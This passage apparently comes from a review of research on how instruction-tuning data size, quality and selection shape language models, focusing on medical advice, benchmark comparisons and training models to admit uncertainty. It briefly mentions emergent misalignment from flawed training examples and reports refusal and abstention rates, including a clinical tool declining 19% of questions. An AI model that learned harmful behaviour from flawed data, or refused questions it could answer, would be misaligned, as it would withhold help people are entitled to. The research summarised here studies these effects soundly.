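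Safety scores also improved. On 200 harmful or malicious requests, the base model Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 when given only the request and 4.29 with URIAL, whose three examples included one tactful refusal. With five more examples, one of them about safety, it scored 4.97, but its helpfulness score on ordinary requests fell from 4.22 to 4.08.

Lin and colleagues also looked at what fine-tuning changes, token by token. They took answers to 1,000 questions from a fine-tuned version of Llama-2 and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position, given the question and the answer so far. The fine-tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the factual content was the same, and the tokens that differed most were largely matters of style, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to warnings and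 refusals.

This is good evidence that the two models share their knowledge, but the percentages understate the change. The base model was continuing an answer that the fine-tuned model had started, so it already had a good deal of guidance. A single token can also reverse the advice, such as the "No" or "Yes" that opens an answer about stopping blood pressure tablets.

Prompting proved a weaker substitute for training in later tests. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, which scores answers to a question and a follow-up out of 10. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with the URIAL prompt, against 8.99 for the finished GPT-4. Most of the gap came from the follow-ups, where the scores were 5.04 and 9.03. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30, roughly as expected from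 the mixture model. With the same high-quality examples, prompting and fine-tuning scored almost equally on first questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the three examples in the prompt. On first questions, Mistral-7B scored 6.99 with the correct question-answer pairs and 6.94 with the answers alone, so removing the questions made little difference. But it scored 5.04 when each answer followed the wrong question, which was worse than its 6.52 with no examples. Under the mixture model, a mismatched pair is evidence of an answerer who ignores the question.

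### Reasoning from about 1,000 examples

The hypothesis came from work on conversation, but in early 2025 two teams reported similar results for mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 difficult questions and had a Google model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed questions that two smaller models could already solve, then chose 1,000 that covered 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the team also made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

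Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers were correct. The team kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning, and the result suggests that it did. This is a very clear case of examples teaching a model how to respond without supplying facts. It would be reckless to infer that wrong answers are harmless in medicine, where a patient may act on them. Flawed examples can also cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads far beyond the subject of the examples.

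Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems, and it scored 57.1% on AIME. Fine-tuning on 114,000 examples from another collection gave 50.2%, and on 100,000 from a third only 6.5%, below the 16.5% they measured before fine-tuning. To test directly whether a model must already have the knowledge, they also fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size and design on the same 817 examples, and it scored 10.0%. The older model had seen less and poorer mathematical text in pretraining, and the examples could not make up for that. A medical developer may therefore find that a set of examples that works well on one base model does little for another.

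Both sets took more effort to build than their size suggests. Ye and colleagues used several strong models to sift tens of millions of problems for their 817. More data could still help. A model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 reasoning examples scored 72.6% on AIME, well above both s1 and LIMO. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

### Skills and facts take longer than style

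In *LIMA*, people or models judged which answer was better. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks whose answers could be marked right or wrong, and trained base models from three families on up to 10,000 examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples. Reasoning errors kept falling, and accuracy followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is the score, $D$ the number of examples and $b$ a constant for each model and task. Under such a law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so the score never levels off.

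They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging instructions from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time, so a developer who relied on that judge would have chosen the less accurate model. On questions that require several facts in sequence, the judge did favour the more accurate model. Med-PaLM showed a similar but milder mismatch. After tuning, its answers agreed with medical consensus much more often but contained incorrect content about as often as before.

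Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a model can learn new facts by writing up 100 news events from after its training data ended. The base model correctly answered 8% of simple questions about these events before training on them and 65% afterwards, which would be impossible if training only changed the shares of a fixed mixture. But these were the same questions it had trained on, and it got only 37% right when it had to use the new fact to answer a different question. For example, after learning which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023, it might be asked who the artist's father was. A model that had first practised multi-step questions got 55% right, or 71% if the event was in the prompt instead of the training data. The medical equivalent would be a model that can recite a new drug warning but overlooks it when a patient mentions taking the drug. These results favour putting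 the current guideline in the prompt over training the model on it.

More time to reason does not reliably make up for missing knowledge either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, a 2025 study, varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Reasoning seems to lie somewhere between style and knowledge. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the token-by-token comparison with a 32-billion-weight reasoning model and smaller models that had no reasoning training. Many of the differences were again stylistic, such as "wait" and "perhaps". But they persisted throughout the answer, at around 30% of tokens, whereas the differences between a base model and an ordinary assistant fade as an answer goes on. A small reasoning model differed far less from the large one,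 so size alone doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

### Putting a number on "superficial"

Part of the disagreement is about words, because the original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

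$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

which is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a set of changes to the weights, and all of these count towards its length. The hypothesis then says that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

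For some tasks the programs are short. Three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. One of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, but much longer programs hardly improved on that. These lengths are upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

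This version of the hypothesis is consistent with the power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found, because it doesn't specify how much information the last few points of accuracy require. Those points matter most in a safety-critical field. Improving a model from poor to fairly good with a few hundred bytes is useful for many purposes, but a dosing assistant that is right 78% of the time is unusable.

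In the same experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that models their developers had already trained further after pretraining needed far shorter programs than base models to reach their best scores. For one small model on the school problems, the required length fell from about 6.2 gigabytes to around a kilobyte, though similar problems in the later training data may explain part of the drop. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result to show that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. But s1 and LIMO both started from a Qwen model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so their small datasets may have relied on that much larger training effort as well as on pretraining.

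### Which examples teach the most?

The choice of examples matters a great deal when the training set is small. In *s1*, training on 1,000 examples picked at random from the high-quality pool gave 36.7% on AIME, and training on 1,000 picked only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the model before training. The paper's final selection of 1,000 gave 50.0% and the full 59,000 gave 53.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels by how well they explained and checked each step, regardless of whether a person or a model had written them. Training on the best level instead of the worst added about 15 percentage points on AIME. Selection can also help in reinforcement learning. *LIMR* (2025) reports that training on 1,389 chosen mathematics problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

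In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) measured an example's value before training. They put each candidate in the prompt and recorded how much it helped the model predict good answers to related but different questions. This loosely resembles measuring the ratio of three in the mixture model. They then trained two models on the best 10% of each of two large datasets, leaving out near-duplicates. In all four cases, a judge model preferred the resulting answers to those of the same model trained on the full dataset.

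The hardest examples were not reliably the most useful. In Han and Huang's two datasets, the most difficult tenth and the most helpful tenth shared only 10.1% and 14.4% of their examples, when chance would give 10%. Ye and colleagues got their best results from the hardest problems, but the two teams meant different things by difficulty. Han and Huang call an example difficult if the question does little to help the model predict the answer, which can happen because the question is demanding or because the answer is poor.

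The selected tenth also did better than the full set on most standard tests, with an exception in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.4% of school mathematics problems after training on all of WizardLM, a dataset of complex multi-step tasks, and 52.8% after training on the selected tenth. Mistral-7B showed a similar gap. The discarded examples evidently contained something useful for mathematics.

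## When does a larger dataset do better than a better one?

A small set of good examples can leave out whole topics, and the risk is easy to calculate when a developer draws questions at random. If a topic makes up a share $q$ of all questions, the probability that at least one of $N$ examples covers it is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If a topic arises once in 1,000 questions, the chance that a random dataset includes it at least once is 6% with 65 examples, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.99% with 10,000. A single example may also be too few to teach the right response. A dataset needs about 9,200 random examples to have a 95% chance of including at least five on the topic.

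One rare topic hardly affects the average, but medicine has many. Suppose 500 equally common ones together account for half the questions a health service receives. A random set of 65 examples would miss about 468 of them, a set of 1,000 would miss about 184, and a set of 10,000 would probably miss none.

Gaps in training data are most dangerous where a rare emergency looks like a common complaint. Most back pain comes from muscles and joints, but occasionally the cause is a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. A model trained only on ordinary back pain would learn to recommend painkillers and gentle movement. That advice is almost always right, but it could kill a patient with a torn aorta.

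An expert can deliberately include the aorta in an exemplar, but nobody can write an exemplar for every drug interaction. Five hundred medicines form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. At 29 minutes per exemplar, the pairs alone would take one doctor about 30 years of full-time work. Most of these combinations don't need their own exemplar. Pretraining text includes drug labels, textbooks and case reports, and if the base model learned about an interaction there, a few varied exemplars may be enough to teach it to check for interactions and report them. Coverage in the later training data matters most when the base model never learned the facts, or when a rare case needs a different response from the common cases it resembles.

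### Guidelines that the model had hardly learned

Brazil's Ministry of Health issues official guidelines on how its public health service should diagnose, treat and monitor patients. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues tried to teach these guidelines to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model with 14 billion weights. Their method combined expert writing with synthetic data. Experts had already written the 178 guidelines, which totaled about 5.4 million tokens after the team shortened the longest ones. Four language models then rewrote them as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with answers, about 70 million tokens in all. The team trained the model to predict this text, much as in pretraining, and then applied reinforcement learning with true-or-false questions.

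One test consists of true-or-false statements in which the false ones change a detail such as a dose, so guessing scores 50%. The second test has open questions, and another model compares each answer with a reference. The table gives results for half of the guidelines, which the model had read in rewritten form during training but had not practised questions on.

| Share correct | True or false | Open questions |
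|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 890 worked answers | 62.1% | 29.4% |
| After training on the 70 million tokens | 71.1% | 86.3% |
| After the 70 million tokens and reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained on this material | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Original model with retrieval | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| Fully trained model with retrieval | 94.0% | 93.3% |

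The 890 worked answers, which covered the other half of the guidelines, barely improved the model's open answers. Even on the guidelines they covered, the score rose only from 30.8% to 32.8%. The original model lacked the facts, and a few hundred examples of how to judge a statement could not supply them. After the model had been trained on the 70 million tokens, the same 890 worked answers raised its true-or-false score by about five points.

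Abonizio and colleagues attribute much of the gain to having several models write the documents. The score on open questions was 66.3% when one model wrote them and 86.3% when four did. But the four models also produced four times as many documents, 17,800 instead of 4,450, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

The training had side effects. The original model called 49.9% of the statements true, almost exactly the correct proportion. Training on the synthetic text raised this to 58.9%, so the model had become more inclined to confirm statements, including those with wrong doses. Reinforcement learning lowered the figure to 53.0%. The model's score on a general test of following instructions fell from 79.7% to 69.3% after training on the full synthetic set.

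The last two rows of the table use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The original model with retrieval beat the fully trained model without retrieval on both tests. A hospital that can keep its guidelines in a searchable database may therefore not need the 70 million tokens. Combining training with retrieval gave the best results, though on the true-or-false test this was the case only when training included its last stage, reinforcement learning. Without that stage, the model trained on the synthetic text scored 94.8% on open questions when given the passages, but only 71.1% on true-or-false questions. Abonizio and colleagues suspect that the model relied partly on what it had learned in training instead of the passages, which would be dangerous if a guideline had changed.

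### Ten million answers from one teacher

The Brazilian project took its knowledge from documents, but developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning about this. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites it among the evidence that training on a stronger model's answers ultimately produced only a superficial imitation. Judging by the loss formula, this may be because the small model can reduce its loss fastest by learning the larger model's style. Confident openings and tidy lists recur in thousands of answers, while a particular fact may appear in only a few.

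Distillation has since achieved much more. *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical models from Tether that are small enough to run on a phone. The team collected 10.2 million multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and health, nearly all written by language models. Baichuan-M3, a medical model with 235 billion weights, then wrote out its reasoning and answer to each. The team trained the small models first on these answers, then on Baichuan-M3's answers to 138,531 established exam questions. Last came reinforcement learning on exam questions, starting with easier ones and moving to those the model still got wrong. At 29 minutes per question, a doctor would have needed about 4.9 million hours to write the first set of answers.

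The table shows results for the larger of the two models, which has 4 billion weights. The exam column averages scores on seven tests with fixed answers. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria written for them by 262 physicians. A model checks each reply against these criteria.

| Stage | Exam average | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 63.1 | 63 |
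| After 10.2 million examples | 67.9 | 74 |
| After 138,531 exam questions | 69.3 | 74 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.5 | 74 |
| Teacher | 74.8 | 77 |

Before any reinforcement learning, the student had closed 53% of the gap to its teacher on exams and 79% on HealthBench. It finished with 70.5 on exams and 74 on HealthBench, against 69.9 and 65 for MedGemma-27B, a Google medical model almost seven times its size. The student's knowledge did improve, though later than its conversation, so the 2023 warning may still be right about the order in which a student learns.

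In a smaller experiment in the same paper, a model of the same size trained on Baichuan-M3's answers to only 170,000 questions scored 71.0 on HealthBench and 63.0 on exams. Training on 60 times as many examples added three points on HealthBench and almost five on exams. The comparison is rough because the two runs may have differed in more than dataset size, but it fits the earlier finding that format soon stops improving while accuracy keeps rising with more data.

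The choice of teacher had an even clearer effect. The team trained two students on the same 170,000 questions, one with answers from Baichuan-M3 and the other with answers from another medical model, Fleming-R1. Their exam averages were 63.0 and 63.4, but their HealthBench scores were 71.0 and 59.5. A developer who looked only at exams would have had no reason to prefer Baichuan-M3 and might have chosen Fleming-R1, whose student handled patients' questions much worse. A third student, trained on a mixture of both teachers' answers, scored 60.0 on HealthBench, so adding Fleming-R1's answers removed nearly all of the advantage.

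HealthBench is closer to real advice than an exam is, but its scores depend on the grader. Three grading models gave the same MedPsy model 74, 66 and 51. It scored 82 on conversations about emergency referrals and 62 in the hardest subset, but these scores don't show whether it lost points for explaining poorly or for failing to send someone to hospital. Vitabile and colleagues also chose their teacher using the tests on which they report the final results, which may have slightly favoured MedPsy. They say that it can make confident but incorrect medical statements and should not diagnose or treat anyone by itself.

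### Why did 10,000 synthetic examples beat larger human-made sets?

MedPsy used far more data than its rivals, but synthetic data can also win with less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, wanted a method that a clinic could use on its own computers, without a large teacher or a library of medical documents. They used Qwen3-4B, a small general model, to write the training data. They also used MeSH, the US National Library of Medicine's official vocabulary of medical terms, to decide what the questions should be about:

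1. The model receives a MeSH term, such as "chronic pain", with its official definition and an aspect to ask about, such as pathology. It writes a multiple-choice question, an explanation and an answer.
2. The model answers its own question three more times. The example survives only if the original answer matches the majority.
3. A program looks for other MeSH terms in the surviving question, such as "spinal nerve roots". Each new term becomes the subject of a further question, and groups of terms become the basis for patient cases.
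4. The process repeats until there are 10,000 examples.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh base model on the resulting data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on the original training sets of three established tests, each containing roughly 10,000 to 200,000 examples.

| Test | Trained on the test's own training set | Trained on SAGE's 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 57.4% | 65.3% |
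| MedQA | 56.8% | 68.2% |
| PubMedQA | 50.6% | 82.0% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the original sets did worse because they were not made for teaching language models to respond to instructions. Many of their answers are only labels, while every SAGE example includes an explanation. The original sets also contain less expert work than they seem to. Experts labelled only 1,000 of PubMedQA's questions, so they can't have labelled most of the 200,000 used here. The result therefore may not mean that a small model writes better medical questions than doctors do. A fairer test of expertise would have had doctors write explanations for the same questions.

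SAGE's process starts from an existing set of 1,000 exam questions with answers by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so it is not entirely home-grown either. That set, called m1k, was one of several on which Li and colleagues trained the same base model:

| Dataset | Examples | Average on five medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| m1k | 1,000 | 63.4% |
| SAGE | 10,000 | 68.1% |
| m23k | 23,000 | 67.4% |
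| MedReason | 33,000 | 58.6% |
| Self-QA | 230,000 | 46.3% |

The largest set, Self-QA, did worst. A model wrote all 230,000 of its examples from MeSH's short definitions, so they added little to those definitions. The best evidence on size comes from m1k and m23k, which one earlier project produced. m23k has 23 times as many examples as m1k and scored four points higher. On a wider group of ten tests, m23k overtook SAGE, 61.4% to 59.8%.

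The number of examples is a poor guide to coverage if a model chooses the topics. Li and colleagues found that two rival methods, in which the model chose its own medical concepts, soon began repeating the same broad combinations. Ten thousand such examples may cover no more than a much smaller set drawn from real questions. Even with varied sources, coverage grows slowly. Patel and colleagues turned web documents into more than a billion question-answer pairs, using 18 million templates based on real users' requests. The number of different templates in use grew roughly as the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so doubling it took about 18 times as many documents.

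The answers in FineInstructions consist mostly of passages copied from the source documents, so they provide human-written knowledge as well as a suitable format. A small model pretrained on 300 billion tokens of these instruction-answer pairs scored 33.0% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 24.0% for one pretrained on the same number of tokens from the original documents.

The SAGE model was unreliable despite its high exam scores. When Li and colleagues asked it medical questions about things that do not exist, it made up answers to 89.3% of them. Models trained with two rival methods did so for 90.8% and 91.6%. The majority vote in step 2 can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and clinicians did not check all the examples.

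### Choosing from millions of examples

Picking out the best few per cent of examples worked in LIMA and for Han and Huang, but it becomes harder as the pool grows. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested many selection methods, choosing up to 2.5 million examples from pools of nearly 6 million. It reports that many earlier methods did worse than picking at random, and that they did worse with larger pools than with smaller ones. The main exception was RDS+, which uses a language model to turn each example into a list of numbers and picks examples whose lists are close to those of a sample of the desired task.

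*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a later method that improved on RDS+. It chose 70,000 or 100,000 examples from 2 million, and models trained on these scored on average 0.7 and 0.6 percentage points higher, respectively, than one trained on all 2 million. Models trained on RDS+'s choices scored slightly lower than the model trained on the full dataset. The improvement in quality is tiny, but a developer can discard 95% of a dataset without lowering the average on four general tests, which would save a lot of computing time.

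Random selection does so well partly because it preserves the pool's variety. A method that looks for the "best" examples may keep choosing similar ones, and then the coverage formula no longer applies. But random selection can miss rare topics, and an average score won't show this. A random 5% of 2 million examples would contain about 100 on a topic that arises once in 1,000 questions, but if a topic appears only twice in the whole pool, there is a 90% chance that neither example will be selected. In a safety-critical field, a developer would do better to include the examples of known emergencies and dangerous interactions first, then sample from the rest.

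Careful selection seems most useful once a model has learned the basics and its remaining weaknesses are visible. The 10 million examples gave MedPsy broad competence. For its last stage of reinforcement learning, the team collected the questions that the model had failed in all five attempts and added half as many that it could answer, for a total of only 2,439 for the larger model. Replacing them with a random set of the same size lowered the larger model's score on MedXpertQA, a test of expert-level reasoning, by five points but hardly affected its scores on easier tests.

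### General models against specialised clinical tools

General models have the largest datasets, so a clinic may not need a medical model. In a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools built for clinicians. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing exam questions correctly, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, and the clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

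These two tests were open to serious objections, and a reviewer called the original design fundamentally flawed, according to the study's *Peer Review File*. The questions were public, so the general models might have been trained on them, and OpenAI had developed both HealthBench and one of the leading models. The researchers responded by adding 100 private questions that clinicians had asked an AI system during their ordinary work. Three physicians from a group of twelve scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written it.

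| System | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, though they agreed only weakly about individual answers. Presentation explained some of the gap, and OpenEvidence's lowest mark, 2.84, was for clarity. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, while the three general models declined between 1% and 3%. Declining can be the safest response when the evidence is poor, so whether UpToDate's higher rate is a fault depends on the questions.

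The physicians found no significant difference in how often the systems gave harmful advice or made things up. With only 100 questions per system, this is weak evidence that they are equally safe. In the low-scoring answers that physicians commented on, the most common faults were missing clinical content and missing safety-critical information. One reviewer pointed out that a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one on NOHARM, a test designed to measure harm.

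The companies attacked the study. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, which the researchers deny. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but the company helped collect the preprint's data and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who took part in neither study, told Spichak that the fluency of general models would give them an advantage in such ratings. She also said there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

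The comparison is less useful to a developer choosing training data than its headline suggests. The researchers did not know how the clinical tools work, and the tools may themselves combine a general model with a search of medical literature. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives a similar caution about its own finding that most medical models did no better than several general ones. The models differed in age, size and overall ability as well as specialisation, so the results can't show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective. A fair test would compare one model before and after medical training. The MedPsy team did this and found that the training helped considerably.

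General models have also improved so quickly that older comparisons are no guide. In *GastroGPT*, a specialist model for gastroenterology averaged 8.1 out of 10 on ten simulated cases, ahead of early versions of Claude at 7.0, Google's Bard at 5.7 and GPT-4 at 5.2. All three general models are now obsolete. Specialised training is still attractive when a model has to be small or cheap. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, about Google's MedGemma family, reports that larger models often did better but took up to 500 times as much computation to run as the smallest MedGemma.

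Neither approach has made models reliable at routine clinical work. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, an evaluation of 95 language models on 87 tasks, from triage to billing, taken from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday clinical documentation, which exam questions do not test.

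## What do experts do with a question that has no ideal answer?

Med-PaLM's clinicians deliberately left some questions out of its exemplars. They wrote answers to randomly drawn questions, then discarded the pairs they thought would set a bad example. Singhal and colleagues explain that the clinicians usually did this when they felt unable to write an "ideal" answer, for instance because nobody knew the information it required. Neither version of their paper gives the number discarded in its main text.

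Patients ask questions that have no ideal answer, and a model will respond even if its training included no examples of them. What it should say depends on why there is no ideal answer.

### Unknown facts, missing details and personal values

Sometimes the answer is unknown to science. Suppose a pregnant woman asks whether a newly approved migraine drug could harm her baby, and nobody has yet studied enough pregnancies to tell. More information about her would not help. An expert can still write a good answer by explaining what researchers do and don't know, and suggesting that she speak to her doctor about older drugs with a longer record of use in pregnancy.

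In other cases medicine has an answer, but the question leaves out a detail the answer depends on. A father who asks how much liquid paracetamol to give his daughter may not have mentioned her weight or the strength of the medicine, and a good answer includes questions about both. Other missing details can't be learned by asking questions. Finding out whether a breast lump is cancerous takes a scan and perhaps a biopsy.

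The right course can also depend on what the patient values. A man with a small, slow-growing prostate cancer can often choose between surgery and regular monitoring. Surgery may leave him incontinent or impotent, while monitoring means living with an untreated cancer that could grow. A doctor can tell him how likely each outcome is, but not how much he should mind it. A good answer sets out the options and asks what matters most to him. (Experts may also hold rival views about what good care is, which is the subject of the next section.)

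In all three cases a clinician could write an excellent example answer, though it would not contain the fact, dose or decision the person asked for. The same is true of "Is blood in phlegm serious?", one of the searches in Med-PaLM's question collections. The answer depends on how much blood there is, how long it has lasted and whether the person smokes, but a clinician can explain this and say when to get help.

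Physicians also seem to agree about how to respond when the facts are unknown. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) measured how often physicians grading the same reply disagreed about whether it met a criterion, using 711 HealthBench prompts that physicians had labelled by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed 28.0% of the time when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked information, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was a genuine medical unknown, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

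This weakens the case for Med-PaLM's rule. Singhal and colleagues give unknown information as an example of a reason to discard a question, but physicians graded replies to such questions as consistently as replies to ordinary ones. The physicians disagreed more when details were missing. The comparison is limited because grading a reply is easier than writing one, and because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

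### What a model learns when the hard questions are missing

Suppose 35 of 100 real questions have no ideal answer and the clinicians drop all 35. None of the remaining 65 exemplars shows how to say that the answer is unknown, although more than a third of real questions call for something other than a direct answer.

In the mixture model, neither these 65 exemplars nor 10,000 more chosen by the same rule can change the odds between an answerer who admits when nobody knows and one who makes something up, because both would write the same answers. But if the clinicians kept five of the dropped questions, and each honest answer was three times as likely to come from the honest answerer as from the other, the odds in favour of the honest answerer would rise by a factor of $3^5$, or 243.

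The figure of 35 is only an illustration, and Med-PaLM's clinicians may have dropped far fewer. The other clinicians who rated answers to the 140 test questions had the option to say that no clear consensus existed. They judged that 92.9% of the human answers agreed with consensus, so at most about ten questions could have lacked one. But that rating would not identify questions that were missing details or whose answers depended on the patient's values.

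A similar gap may have affected much larger datasets. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, including questions with unknown answers, missing context or answers that depend on personal views. Replies that expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification also counted as abstention. They tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning improved abstention on most types of question but sharply reduced it when the context was incomplete. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions of that type. They did not test this by adding more, but the selection effect would produce such a shortage.

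### The case for dropping them

A developer with only 65 exemplars has good reason to be strict. One bad exemplar makes up 1.5% of the set, compared with 0.002% of a set of 50,000, and it comes up repeatedly in training. If clinicians felt obliged to write something for all 100 questions, they might answer 35 of them with a vague "please see your doctor", and the model could learn to say this to people who needed a real answer.

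The clinician may also be mistaken about what is unknown. A surgeon who hasn't heard of a recent dermatology trial might write an example answer stating that nobody knows whether a treatment works, which would teach the model to withhold a fact it had learned in pretraining. Even a correct statement that something is unknown goes out of date when someone publishes the missing study.

Dropping a question is better than inventing an answer, but a clinician can also write a specific, checked statement of what is uncertain. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores how well answers express uncertainty on a five-point scale. A generic suggestion to consult a doctor earns 2, while an answer that identifies the missing evidence, such as a chest X-ray, earns 3. To earn 5, an answer must separate what is established, probable, possible and unresolved, explain the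 important sources of uncertainty and, where relevant, suggest a sensible next step.

On this scale, answering the pregnant woman with "ask your doctor" would score a 2, and adding that too few pregnant women have taken the drug might raise it to a 3. To score a 5, a clinician would have to look up the animal studies and the record of similar drugs. That could easily take longer than answering an ordinary question, which may be another reason to drop the question when time is short.

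### Training a model to say that it doesn't know

An early experiment tested what happens when the training data do include admissions of uncertainty. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that a model trained only on correct answers learns to guess, because it never sees an example of anything else. Their method had three steps:

1. The base model answers every question in the training set, and a program compares its answers with the correct ones.
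2. The program adds "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model was right, and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the resulting text.

The table shows how often three small, now obsolete models refused the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware test. Zhang and colleagues told the untrained and ordinarily fine-tuned versions that they were allowed to refuse.

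| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 18.9% | 5.2% | 91.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.0% | 34.8% | 95.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.0% | 12.2% | 96.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made two of the models refuse less often and one refuse more often, so training on confident answers doesn't always reduce refusals. R-Tuning had a far larger effect, and results were similar on two other sets of unanswerable questions. But a model that refused every question would score 100% on these sets. Their questions also defy common sense or mention invented concepts, which probably makes them easier to recognise as unanswerable than questions that medical research hasn't settled.

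The labels in R-Tuning describe the model's knowledge, not the state of science. A clinician can mark a question that medicine can't answer, but can't tell from reading a question whether a particular model has learned the answer. To find out, the developer has to put the question to each new model. The labels can also be wrong, because they depend on comparing the model's answers with an answer key. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer can fail an exact match because the key omits a valid alternative. R-Tuning would label such an answer "unsure" and so train the model to express uncertainty about a correct answer.

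Using a newer or larger model did not solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and found that size made almost no difference to how well they abstained. The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but hardly ever on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out details of the patient's case.

Models with extra training in reasoning did worse, abstaining 24% less on average than the models they were built from. One was a version of s1, whose training problems were all meant to have solutions, so the model had little chance to learn that some questions don't. It sometimes made up the missing information. The reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish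 solvable from unsolvable problems and still fail to abstain.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models more directly, using multiple-choice medical exam questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini remove the details needed to find the answer, then gave models both versions of the questions, with and without an option to abstain. To measure uncertainty, they counted how many options a model's list of plausible answers needed for a 90% chance of including the right one.

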